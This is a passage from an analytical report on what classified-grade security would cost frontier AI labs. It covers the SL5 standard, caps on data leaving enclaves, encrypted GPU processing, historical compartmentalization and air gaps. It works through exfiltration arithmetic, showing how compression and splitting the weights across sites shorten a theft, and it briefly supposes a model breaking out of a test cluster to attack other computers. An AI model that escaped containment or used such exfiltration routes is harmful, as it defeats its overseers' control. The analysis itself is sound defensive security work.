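Still, the panel wanted strict protection for whatever had to stay secret. Seitz's task force similarly argued that cutting classified material by 90 percent would let the Pentagon guard the rest more rigorously. For a frontier project, this suggests very strong security around the weights and a few of the newest training recipes, with much freer exchange about everything else. It counts against Aschenbrenner's proposal to put all research staff in SCIFs. But the researchers developing the next model may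 need those few recipes every day, and slowing their work would hurt the project most.

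## The case that strong protection can be made cheap

Supporters and opponents of classified-grade security mostly picture an AI company adopting the guarded rooms, clearances and compartments of existing government programs. A third group, which includes many security engineers, thinks strong protection could slow research much less. They blame much of the slowdown on rules designed for other kinds of work, and on companies that prepare so late that they have to interrupt research to catch up.

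Thiergart (2025) gave the bluntest statement of this view in *Security*, a talk she delivered as co-leader of the SL5 Task Force. She said the extreme compartmentalization typical of American secret programs would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to AI companies. She also thought government clearances take too long and few leading engineers would move to the desert to live beside a data center. She wanted the industry to adapt government methods where it could and otherwise invent new ones.

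In a talk titled *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) described how starting late on security could interrupt research. Painter is policy director at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. He said that some companies reach the frontier with fewer than 30 employees, and that one person had told him such a company might have to halt its research and put the whole team to work on security. The halt would be a one-time loss, unlike the continuing delay from a rule that slows daily work, and a company could avoid part of the halt if someone else prepared in advance.

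### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force began that preparation in March 2025 and published a draft standard a year later. Its technical group now has about 100 members. The draft's acknowledgments include OpenAI's head of security, a deputy head of security at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), though they don't necessarily endorse all of it. The task force wants SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029.

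The draft focuses on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips, suppliers and staff vetting. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that security is simpler and cheaper to include in a data center from the start. Companies plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly on AI data centers, and are already putting up buildings that may later need this protection.

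Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as additions to a widely used catalogue of security rules from NIST, the American standards agency, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what is new. NIST (2026) put the SL5 additions on the agenda of a July workshop on AI data center security.

Several parts of the design are meant to protect research speed. Outside the enclaves that hold the weights, code can run in a confined environment without a full human review first. The detailed rules on incoming data require human review only of items that automated checks have flagged, or just a sample of those.

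Other parts look burdensome. Everyone on the network has to work in a Red Zone, and only people with the highest of five internal clearance levels may enter one without an escort. The company would therefore have to give nearly all its researchers its deepest vetting or pay for many escorts. Two authorized people must also be present at all times, so a researcher could not stay late alone to finish an experiment.

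The SL5 Task Force says that reaching SL5 while keeping productivity would require unprecedented coordination among companies and governments. Neither the draft's design overview nor Thiergart's talk gives a percentage for the slowdown that would remain. The design is meant to preserve productivity, but nobody has yet run a laboratory this way to see whether it does.

### Limits on outgoing data

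A hardware cap on the rate at which data can leave an enclave is probably the mechanism in the draft that would slow research least. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes (2 million megabytes) and the cap is 1 megabyte a second. A thief who controlled the whole link would need 2 million seconds, or about 23 days, to copy the weights. A thief who used only a tenth of the link to avoid notice would need about 231 days, and by then the project would probably have a better model.

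Researchers would hardly notice this cap when they read the model's answers, because a megabyte holds roughly 170,000 words of English.

A thief could shorten the 23 days by compressing the model. Storing each number in the model with a quarter as many bits would shrink the file to 500 gigabytes, at some loss of quality, and the theft would take less than six days. If the project kept copies at four sites, each with its own cap, the thief could take a quarter of the compressed file from each and finish in about a day and a half. A project would have to account for all its copies when setting its caps, and stop anyone from running compression software inside an enclave. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled on a cap.

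They also warn that the method works only while the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave. To save bandwidth, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining results inside the enclave before sending them out.

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind. It expected to lower them over time until even a thief who had broken into much of its system would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. Setting the limits also forced Anthropic to learn how data left its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks. This is modest evidence that good security can have side benefits, although Anthropic gave no figure for any slowdown in research.

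Anthropic aimed these measures at sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, so they fall short of classified-grade security. The other controls it named included lists of approved software and two-person approval for access to weights, but not an air gap or encrypted processing.

### Using a model without touching it

Most people at an AI lab need a model's answers much more often than they need its weights. A project can therefore isolate the weights and let researchers send questions through a narrow gateway that returns only the answers. Approved code can enter through the same gateway.

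RAND's SL5 data center design, with its one-way links, takes this idea furthest. RAND thinks companies could build such sites today with proven technology. But it says their limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for many uses, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

A gateway is much less useful to people who train a model, adjust it afterward or study its internals. Their programs need direct access to the weights, and the SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside the enclaves. A researcher studying a model's internals might normally run a few lines of code, look at the result and change the code many times in an hour. In an enclave, each new version would need testing and signing. The delay would be small if an automated system could do this in seconds, but it could take up much of the day if a person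 had to approve each version.

A company couldn't sell access to a model it kept on the SL5 network, because the network is air-gapped. Thiergart said in her talk that it was an open question whether companies could keep running models for users under SL5. The draft argues that once models can automate AI research, a company will gain more from using them for research than from selling access to them. The company could then sell access to older models at less protected sites and keep its newest one on the SL5 network. This would also stop rivals from distilling the newest model, but the company would lose sales that help pay for its chips.

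### Encrypted processing on chips

Encryption usually protects a file only while it is stored or sent between computers. The computer has to decrypt the file to use it, and anyone who controls the machine can then read it. Confidential computing keeps the data in a protected area that even the machine's administrator can't read. The hardware can also prove which software it started with, so the owner of a model's weights can check the machine before sending them.

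In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential computing slows models down. They ran the same models on one machine with Nvidia's B200 chips, once with the protection on and once with it off.

| Task | Chips used | Cost of encrypted processing |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model with unmodified software | 1 | 35–39% |
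| Running a model with improved software | 1 | Under 1% |
| Running a large model, well configured | 8 | About 3% |
| Training with 16-bit numbers | 8 | 10–13% |
| Training with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |

The chips calculated at almost full speed. The delays came from encrypted communication, either between the chips or between a chip and the computer's main processor. Encryption raised the time to send one instruction to a chip from 3.5 microseconds to about 16. It made each step of a test program take 2.4 times as long when the program sent the step's 181 instructions separately, but only 4 percent longer when it sent them as one package.

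This is the best evidence that poor design can cause most of the slowdown from a security measure. Poor design may also explain some of the disagreement among earlier tests on Nvidia's older H100 chips. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found that a model could process 4 to 8 percent less text, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that users waited about 21 to 30 percent longer for a response.

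Better software can't remove most of the slowdown in training, because the chips have to exchange so much encrypted data. But a company could make up for a loss of 10 to 13 percent by using somewhat more chips, if it could get them. That would use up money more than research time. Hiring more people wouldn't as easily make up for researchers being unable to discuss their work.

The training figures are also the least certain, because frontier models train on thousands of chips across many machines, and Asad and Grunseid tested only one machine. Encrypted mode blocks the usual direct route between a chip and the network, so data has to go through the main processor instead. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training across machines. They also work for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits if the technology looks practical.

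Encrypted mode also turns off the software that records in detail what a chip is doing, because a spy could use those records to learn secrets. Engineers use those records to find out why a program is slow. They could do some of this work on an unprotected machine with a harmless model, but problems that appear only in encrypted mode would be harder to find.

Even with these overheads, current chips don't provide the protection that the SL5 draft requires. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the B200, depend on the main processor to keep data isolated, and that commercial designs aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. A spy who controlled the rest of the computer might also combine several permitted operations to leak data. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether suitable chips will arrive in time, so the measured overheads may not apply to the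 hardware an SL5 project would use. A paper on Anthropic's website explains how encrypted processing could protect a model while it answers questions, the use with the lowest measured overhead.

### A prototype in a government facility

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposed in 2026 that the government build an SL4 or SL5 computing cluster as a working example. The Department of War, the intelligence agencies, the government's AI testing center and research organizations such as RAND would agree on guidelines for protecting weights and then set up the cluster in a government facility. AI companies, chipmakers or cloud providers could donate the hardware for a pilot.

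The government would use the cluster for its own sensitive work, and companies could move a very capable model there in an emergency. They could also test new models in it, with less risk that a model would break out and attack other computers.

IFP cites RAND's estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a small demonstration and $277 million to $345 million for a larger facility. Even the larger figure is well under 1 percent of what companies plan to spend on data centers in a year. A shared prototype would also mean that companies don't each have to solve the same engineering problems, which would matter most to small companies like the one Painter described. For wider use, IFP points to the national program that Nevo proposed.

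But these prices are for a site that runs finished models. The prototype would show whether the locks, links and chips work and how much they cost, but not how much this security would slow several hundred researchers developing the next model. Moving a model there in an emergency also wouldn't help if spies had already copied it from the company's own servers.

### RAND's experts on the cost of guarding ideas

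The main evidence against the view that strong protection can be cheap comes from RAND's study of algorithmic insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that protecting ideas "requires broader restrictions on daily work" than protecting weights. Their experts disagreed about whether the strongest measures were worthwhile, but those who wanted strong security did not generally dispute that it would be very costly, and those who stressed the cost did not generally dispute the need for security. The position of those who wanted strong security is the stronger evidence, because they have a reason to play down the cost.

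The study centered on a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty people took part, ten in person and ten remotely in their own time, and the researchers also held eight 45-minute interviews. Participants rated how feasible various attacks were and how well different defenses would work. Nobody measured how much research time the defenses would take, so the finding about productivity is based on the participants' opinions.

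Most of the people RAND listed were security specialists. It listed four under security engineering, four under security leadership, and three each under hardware security and spying through human contacts, but only one under AI research. Security specialists may know very well what a SCIF costs an intelligence agency, but they are less likely to know how often an AI researcher needs a result from another team. They could therefore overestimate or underestimate the damage from cutting off that contact.

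Participants also disagreed about how much of the strictest protection was necessary. Some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those with an intelligence background considered them essential for protection against states. If the doubters are right, a project could drop some of the more expensive measures without losing much security. But nearly everyone agreed that spying through people was a primary risk, and that protecting ideas required dividing information into compartments.

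The cheaper mechanisms do little about either. A ten-page description of a new training method, at about 30 kilobytes, would pass through the capped link in the earlier example in about 0.03 seconds, and a researcher could pass on the main idea without using the link at all. Thiergart herself called algorithmic secrets much harder to protect than weights. The building rules in her team's draft depend on whether a project is mainly guarding against the theft of weights or also against the theft of ideas.

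A project that mainly wanted to protect its weights could put them behind caps and gateways and keep the rest of its research at ISL2, where RAND expects little extra burden. Many of its researchers might then work at nearly full speed, although those who train and study the models directly would still lose time. This would make it much harder for spies to copy the finished model, though they could still learn how to build the next one.

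## How much compartmentalization slows research

A project has to limit what its own researchers know if it wants to stop a rival from learning how to build the next model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat compartmentalization as the central principle for protecting insights, because it reduces how many places hold an idea and how many people know all of it. Nobody seems to have measured how much compartmentalization slows AI research. The best evidence comes from people who worked on the atomic bomb or on secret military aircraft, and many of them had a stake in the argument.

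### How compartments lose time

Compartmentalization most obviously slows research by causing duplicated work. Quist notes that scientists who can't see what others have discovered waste effort discovering it again. In an AI lab, two teams might each spend a month learning that the same way of cleaning data makes a model worse. A manager who knew the details of both projects could prevent this, but strict compartments leave few such managers.

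Compartments can also hide a mistake from the people who would notice it. A team might misread a test result because of a quirk in software that another team wrote. The team that wrote it would recognize the problem at once, but they never see the result.

Some ideas depend on knowing two things at once. Suppose a lab has ten new training techniques, which make 45 possible pairs. If everyone knows all ten, anyone can try any pair. If researchers in one compartment know five and those in a second know the other five, each group can try ten pairs, and nobody can try the remaining 25. Most of those 25 are probably useless, so the lab might lose nothing, or it might lose the best idea of the year, and it would have no way to tell which.

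Even when researchers share results across compartments, they may share them badly. According to Quist, people pass on research techniques best by meeting and demonstrating them. In open research, news often reaches a laboratory through a "technological gatekeeper", a well-connected colleague who picks it up outside and spreads it. Researchers in classified fields rely mostly on written reports and don't seem to have gatekeepers. In RAND's scenario, the summary of the secret recipe could answer Dr. Chen's question, but she might have learned more from watching the other team work.

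### Groves's rule and its exceptions

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project from September 1942, wanted each member to understand his own part and "nothing more". Isegoria's *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his part* (2025) quotes the line from his memoir. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

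The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* traces the compartmentalization Groves inherited to June 1940, when the government's uranium committee came under military-style rules that strictly required it. The project's leaders wanted to keep Germany and Japan from learning about the bomb, because either country might speed up its own program or sabotage the American one. They also wanted the weapon to come as a surprise.

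Groves also thought the rule helped people concentrate, an attitude the Nuclear Museum sums up as "Stick to your knitting!" This was reasonable for most of the workforce. Goldberg (1995) points out in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical parts of the project. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, Ord (2022) puts peak employment at a little over 125,000 people and estimates that about two thirds of all the labor went into construction. Scientific work took only 8 percent of the money. A welder could build a factory wall without knowing what the factory would make, so the rule probably caused very little delay for much of the project.

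Compartmentalization also limited what a careless person on the Manhattan Project could give away, because most workers knew only part of the project. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) reports that there were more than 1,500 leak investigations despite the compartments. According to the National Counterintelligence Center, most of the leaks that investigators uncovered came from carelessness or ignorance.

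Groves made exceptions when security threatened to delay the bomb. In July 1943 he ordered a clearance for Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist he had chosen to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, even though a counterintelligence officer suspected that Oppenheimer still had communist connections. Groves later wrote that in such decisions "Speed of accomplishment was paramount."

Los Alamos was the largest exception to compartmentalization. Scientists there rebelled against it, and Oppenheimer insisted that they needed weekly colloquia to solve difficult problems. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes a June 1943 memo in which Oppenheimer looked for a middle ground between the complete exchange most scientists wanted and Groves's rule. The senior scientists could talk fairly freely with one another, but a fence, guards and mail censors separated them from everyone else.

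Richard Feynman's *Los Alamos From Below* gives some idea of how much free talk among scientists helped the work. Feynman was a very junior member of the laboratory when he arrived, but he recalls that Hans Bethe, the head of the theory division, liked to test ideas by arguing with him, because Feynman would tell him when he was wrong. Niels Bohr later sought him out for the same reason. Before moving to Los Alamos, Feynman had also visited each research group in Chicago to learn what it was doing. When one man described a problem that had occupied his group for three months, Feynman suggested a different approach, and the man solved it in half an hour.

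Feynman told these stories to entertain, and he is usually their hero. But the Chicago visit is a good example of what a project loses when nobody may go from group to group. The openness at Los Alamos also helped Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, spy for the Soviet Union.

### What Szilard blamed on compartments

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, was a leading critic of Groves's rule and believed it had slowed the project. He was hardly a neutral witness. *Leo Szilard*, from the US Energy Department's information office (OSTI), covers his feud with Groves. But he had no general objection to secrecy, and wanted to hide discoveries from Germany while still sharing them with the colleagues who needed them. Ord calls him the person most associated with the push to keep fission research secret, and he persuaded Fermi to withhold the graphite results.

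One long delay partly fits his complaint. A uranium-235 bomb has to use fast neutrons, because with slow ones the uranium would blow itself apart before much of it had reacted. Ord writes that the American program missed this for two years, until the British explained both the problem and the solution. The British had already sent a report on their work, but Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, had filed it away without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had answered.

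Hiding a report from the program's own scientists shows a serious problem with internal communication, but we can't determine from this episode how many months of delay compartmentalization itself caused. Ord also describes the committee as badly run and short of money, and the rules on compartments took effect only in June 1940, partway through the two years. A more energetic chairman could have circulated the report among cleared scientists without breaking any rule.

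Compartmentalization may also have slowed uranium separation. The project developed several methods in parallel, and its two largest plants, which used different methods, took about half of the total budget. The project's leaders realized only very late in the war that each method worked best at a different stage of purification. They then linked the plants in a chain, which greatly improved efficiency. Someone who knows several methods well is more likely to think of such a combination. But Ord doesn't blame compartmentalization for the delay. The leaders had at first set one method aside because it couldn't produce weapons-grade uranium alone, so they may just have been looking for the best single method rather than a way to combine several.

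### Feynman's computing group

Feynman's most famous story about secrecy is about the operators of the IBM punch-card machines that Los Alamos used to calculate how different bomb designs would behave. Many of the operators were young soldiers whom the army had picked for their technical ability. *The Los Alamos Computing Facility During the Manhattan Project* (Archer, 2021) reports that their unit had the highest average score of any unit on the army's classification test. But nobody told them what the numbers on the cards meant.

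Feynman took over the group in early 1945 and found it working very slowly. Oppenheimer got special permission from the security officers for Feynman to give the operators a lecture on the purpose of their work. Feynman remembered a "complete transformation" in which the operators began to improve the methods, invented several of the programs and worked at night without supervision.

| | Feynman's account | Archer's history |
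|---|---|---|
| Output before | 3 problems in 9 months | Less than 1 a month |
| Output after | 9 problems in 3 months | 12 problems from April to July 1945 |
| Explanation | The operators learned what the work was for | The lecture motivated them, but running up to three problems at once was a major part of the gain |

Feynman calls this nearly ten times as fast, and his figures give nine. Later in the same account, however, a colleague says the group is finishing "nearly two problems a month", which would be only about six times the old rate. Archer's count of 12 problems in four months, or three a month, supports the higher figure for the later output.

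Much of the increase came from a change in method. Each problem was a stack of cards that passed from one machine to the next, so most of the machines were idle at any moment. The operators began using cards of different colors so that they could run two or three problems at once. This could have tripled output at most, which would leave another threefold gain to explain on Feynman's figures, but it might explain nearly all of the gain on Archer's looser figure for the earlier output.

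Other things had changed too. Stanley Frankel, who had started the program, became so absorbed in playing with the machines that he stopped supervising anyone, and Feynman replaced him. Archer thinks the lecture probably took place in April 1945, after a month when the group finished nothing, so some recovery was likely anyway. Faster multiplying machines had been in use since November 1944, too early to explain a sudden jump in April, although they may have made it larger.

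Los Alamos National Laboratory credits Feynman with cutting the time per calculation from three months to less than three weeks. This probably describes the average rate of output, because Feynman says several problems ran at once and each still took much longer than three weeks.

The lecture may still deserve much of the credit, because people who understand a calculation can find better ways to do it. For example, the operators found a way to fix errors without starting again. A mistake on one card affected only the neighboring cards in the next cycle, then spread gradually through the pack. The operators took about ten cards from around the mistake, ran that small pack through quickly, and put the corrected cards back with the rest. They would have found this hard to think of if the cards had been meaningless numbers to them.

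But the main evidence that the lecture made the group faster is Feynman's own account. He gave the lecture and ran the group, so he had reason to remember it as a success. His story is good evidence that not telling capable people what their work is for can waste a lot of their ability, but it doesn't establish that secrecy made the group nine times slower.

### The danger at Oak Ridge

Feynman also describes a mistake that could have killed people. Staff at the plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, were learning to separate uranium-235 and kept measuring the purity of their samples incorrectly, despite written instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè wanted to go and see what they were doing, but the army at first refused because its policy was to keep information about the bomb at Los Alamos.

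When Segrè finally got there, he saw workers moving a large container of uranium dissolved in water, and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way. The officers in charge knew roughly how much purified uranium a bomb needed, and that the plant would never hold that much. They did not know that water slows neutrons and makes them far more effective. Feynman says that in water, perhaps a hundredth as much uranium could start a reaction that released deadly radiation.

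Feynman inspected the plant and found the danger was worse than Segrè had reported, because workers had stacked boxes of uranium on both sides of the same wall. A colonel wanted him to give the staff a list of safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people couldn't follow the rules unless they understood them. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The staff then set up groups to make their own calculations, and engineers began to redesign the plant.

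The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* confirms that Feynman went to Oak Ridge to help with safety, but the details and conversations come from Feynman himself. If he is right, the Los Alamos physicists who understood the danger couldn't see the plant, and the plant's staff didn't recognize the danger. A serious accident might have delayed the bomb more than all the project's duplicated work did. Because no such accident happened, counting the hours lost to secrecy would leave out this risk.

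Inconvenient rules can also weaken security by leading people to work around them. After the war, the man who decided which Los Alamos documents to declassify grew tired of walking to the library's guarded vault, so he had every document copied and kept the copies in nine filing cabinets in his office. While waiting for him one day, Feynman guessed the combination from a well-known mathematical constant and found that it opened all nine cabinets. An AI lab that made researchers wait days for each document could expect them to keep their own copies too.

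### Secret aircraft and settled designs

Skunk Works, the development division of the aircraft company Lockheed, is the usual example of a secret program that moved quickly. It built advanced military planes with small teams, and its designers worked close to the people who made the parts. Outsiders knew very little about the work, but an engineer could usually walk over and ask a question. Secrecy may still have raised costs without slowing the work much, because a company can pay for guards and separate workshops without interrupting its designers.

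In 1991 the Defense Department canceled the A-12 Avenger II, a stealth attack plane for the American navy that was late, too heavy and over budget. Its contractors, McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics, said the government had not shared useful stealth know-how from earlier secret programs. If so, they had to rediscover what other American engineers already knew. But the contractors made this claim in a long legal fight over who should pay for the failure, and the courts never settled it because the evidence was secret. The plane might have failed even with better access.

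The two programs differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. It fits the evidence from Los Alamos, a sealed laboratory whose scientists could talk to one another and did difficult research quickly. Ord cites an Atomic Heritage Foundation estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists worked on the bomb across the country, with a third to a half of them at Los Alamos, or roughly 2,000 to 5,000 people. A secret project can apparently allow a good deal of free talk even in a group that large, though conversation is easier in small teams.

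Sigint Historian (2022) writes that after the war GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, replaced most of the internal compartments used by its wartime predecessor at Bletchley Park with careful vetting, and let staff share knowledge much more freely once they were inside. It still didn't give everyone access to everything, and it could still strictly compartment its reports among outside readers. This arrangement relies mostly on careful hiring and keeping outsiders out, so it puts relatively little burden on daily work, but it also makes each disloyal employee more dangerous.

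How much people need to talk depends on how far the project has settled its design. According to Ord, the uranium bomb was fairly simple in concept but needed vast amounts of low-skilled labor, whereas the hardest problems of the plutonium bomb were conceptual. A construction team with a finished plan can divide the work into separate tasks and describe each one in writing, but researchers who don't yet know which approach will work can't say in advance whose knowledge they will need. Builders need some contact with researchers too, because, as Oak Ridge shows, even a fairly settled plan can contain a problem that only somebody from another compartment would notice.

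### Compartments inside AI labs

In June 2024, Situational Awareness said that thousands of people across the leading AI labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no internal barriers. Some labs have since added barriers. In 2025, OpenAI reportedly restricted some sensitive projects to small groups of cleared staff. Other employees could presumably still work much as before, so this is much less strict than RAND's ISL5, under which staff in one top compartment may not belong to another.

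The few dozen people who Aschenbrenner thinks need to know the details of each breakthrough would fit into such groups, although he thinks more may need the general idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a company might not be able to rely on guarding only its few most important secrets. Both could be right about different secrets. Small groups could protect the hundreds of settings behind a new way of cleaning data, but they would do little to protect an advance whose general idea is most of the secret.

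Parts of a frontier project resemble the construction work at Oak Ridge. Electricians building a data center don't need to know how the next model works, and neither do most salespeople, so keeping the newest training methods from them should slow research very little. Once a lab has settled the plan for a large training run, it can also divide much of the remaining work into fairly separate tasks, as long as someone who understands the whole plan watches for problems.

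Research on new methods is much more like Los Alamos. Nobody knows in advance which idea will work, and a small change to the data can affect how well a new model design performs. Several hundred researchers could share most of their results within one well-guarded site, as a larger group did at Los Alamos. Separating them into strict compartments would make them much more likely to miss useful combinations of ideas.

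Feynman's ninefold improvement is a poor guide to how much compartmentalization would slow AI research, because his operators did not know what they were calculating. An AI researcher in a compartment would know the purpose of their own project and would usually understand the field well. The faulty measurements at Oak Ridge are a closer match, because people there also had written instructions but couldn't easily talk to the experts who wrote them.

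The total slowdown would depend on how much of the project's time goes into such research. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project spends half of each year on developing new methods and half on training runs that follow a settled plan. If compartments made the first half take 50 percent longer and didn't affect the second, 12 months of work would take 15, a 20 percent drop in speed. The slowdown would stay within the 10 percent that Aschenbrenner used as an illustration only if compartments lengthened the research half by no more than about 22 percent. That seems achievable if a few groups guard their recipes and everyone else talks freely. It seems much less likely if every researcher has to send questions through a security officer, as Dr. Chen does at ISL5.

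## What air gaps and restricted tools cost when AI does much of the research

Compartments make it harder for researchers to exchange ideas, while air gaps and tool restrictions make it harder to write code and run experiments, and AI now does much of that work. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2024, largely because Claude writes much of it, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. An air gap that cut researchers off from such a model would slow them far more than it would have in 2024. The slowdown might be much smaller at a company with its own model inside the air gap.

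### A software fix behind an air gap

Suppose a researcher's training program crashes because of a bug in an open-source package. On an ordinary network, she searches for the error message, installs a corrected version and restarts the program within ten minutes. On an air-gapped network, she can't search the web or send the crash record to the package's developers. Someone has to download the new version on an outside machine, scan it, review it and bring it in. If it needs a newer version of another package, that package has to go through the same steps. If each round took a day, three rounds would turn a ten-minute fix into a three-day one, although she could work on something else in the meantime.

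A project can avoid many of these delays by keeping local copies of popular packages and their manuals. Fixes, including security fixes, will still arrive late, so a flaw that outsiders already know about may stay unpatched inside the network for weeks.

The delay can be much longer when the outside product is an AI model. In May 2024, Microsoft installed OpenAI's GPT-4 on an air-gapped network for American intelligence agencies, about 14 months after the model's public release. Microsoft said the work took 18 months, and the agencies still had to test and accredit the system. Later that year, Anthropic, Amazon and the software company Palantir brought Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a network for Secret information less than five months after its release. That network had a lower classification, which may explain part of the difference.

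Contracts, construction and accreditation contributed to these delays, so the air gap alone didn't cause them. The delays also affected agencies waiting for someone else's model. An AI company that trains its models on the protected network doesn't have to wait for them to be delivered.

### Researchers' hours and computing power

Losing working time slows progress only if working time is the bottleneck. Suppose a lab has enough chips to run 100 experiments a week, and its researchers think of 130 worth running. If an air gap cuts the number of ideas to 110, the chips stay just as busy, and the lab only has fewer ideas to choose from. If it cuts the number to 80, a fifth of the chips' time goes unused.

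Real labs probably fall between these cases. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives both inputs a share of the credit:

*research speed = labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45*

Here, labor means how much researchers accomplish in a given time, so it rises when AI helps them and falls when security slows them down. By this formula, a 20 percent loss of labor slows research by about 12 percent. The formula can also roughly estimate how much other security measures might slow research.

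| Effect of security | Remaining research speed | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers accomplish 20% less | 0.80^0.55 = 0.88 | 12% |
| Researchers accomplish half as much | 0.50^0.55 = 0.68 | 32% |
| Encrypted processing uses up 13% of computing power | 0.87^0.45 = 0.94 | 6% |
| New chips always arrive three months late | 0.76^0.45 = 0.88 | 12% |
| Half the chips have to stay outside the air gap | 0.50^0.45 = 0.73 | 27% |

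The figure for late chips is based on computing power tripling every year, as Kwa says it currently does. A project that is always three months behind then has 76 percent of the computing power it would otherwise have. Such a delay could easily happen if every new data center needed accreditation before researchers could use it.

By this formula, researchers could lose about 17 percent of their output before the project slowed by 10 percent, the figure Aschenbrenner used as an illustration. Within that limit, researchers could spend a fair amount of time waiting at an air gap, but the project could leave few chips outside it.

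Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also find that restricting chips has a large effect. In their example, a company uses 64 percent of its computing power to make its models more capable. They estimate that capping this share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay the period of very fast, AI-driven progress by about a year. Their aim is to slow AI down, but a guarded project would be in a similar position if most of its chips were in buildings that didn't meet its security rules.

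An air gap also makes it harder to move chips between research and serving customers. In the same example, 19 percent of the computing power serves customers. A company can normally shift chips to research when demand is low, but chips on an air-gapped network can't go back to serving customers an hour later, so the company would have to decide on the split in advance.

The formula is only a rough guide. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with some of his assumptions, and the formula weights all lost working time equally. An hour that a senior researcher loses just before a large training run may matter much more than an hour someone else loses in a quiet week.

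### Losing an AI assistant

Kwa used the eightfold rise in code to estimate how much more Anthropic's researchers accomplish with AI. He assumed they had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI didn't help with the other half. In a standard economic model, their total output is then multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. By Greenblatt's formula, research then moves 1.77 times as fast if computing power stays constant.

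If researchers who work 1.77 times as fast with AI assistants moved behind an air gap without them, their work would slow by 44 percent. In 2022, a rule against AI assistants would have hardly slowed research at all.

The true loss may be smaller. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. AI may write longer programs for the same purpose, and researchers may ask for programs they would not have bothered to write themselves. Kwa estimates that if AI code were 1.83 times as long as human code, researchers would accomplish only about twice as much as before. Losing the assistant would then slow research by 32 percent. His central estimate is 2.5 times as much, which implies a 40 percent slowdown.

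Researchers may not be able to judge accurately how much AI speeds up their work. In an early 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. The median respondent to an Anthropic survey in March 2026 reported four times the output with AI. The respondents had better tools and more practice than the programmers in the trial, but the trial is still a good reason to treat self-reports with caution. The same caution applies to anyone's estimate, from experience, of how much an air gap would slow them down.

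For its study of Anthropic, METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews, and examined data on its models, chips, employees and use of AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the models' scores on a combined index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of it.

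These figures can also be used to estimate roughly how much losing AI would slow Anthropic's research. If the pace of model improvement rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.18, which is 38 percent slower than now. This is close to the estimates from Kwa's method, even though one method uses test scores and the other counts lines of code.

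The agreement is encouraging, but METR's estimate of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how it analyzed the tests. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, which would put the loss at about 23 percent. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Many of the tests also have clear right answers, and AI may help less with the vaguer problems in research.

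Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other developers move faster.

A little earlier, IFP had found the evidence mixed. As of August 2026, independent tests by the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speedup in AI progress. IFP also thought fully automating AI research might only keep progress going at its existing rate, for example because researchers ran short of data. In that case, a project without AI assistants would still fall behind, because it would lack the help that others needed just to keep up.

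METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI from speeding up Anthropic's research further over the next year. If METR is right, losing AI tools will slow research by a growing amount.

### Projects that depend on someone else's model

A guarded project may fall behind just by using old AI models. Kwa gives figures for how much code each person at Anthropic produced in three successive quarters, and the same formulas convert these figures into research speeds.

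| Tools available | Code per person, compared with before AI | Research speed | Slowdown compared with the newest tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | 1.77 | None |
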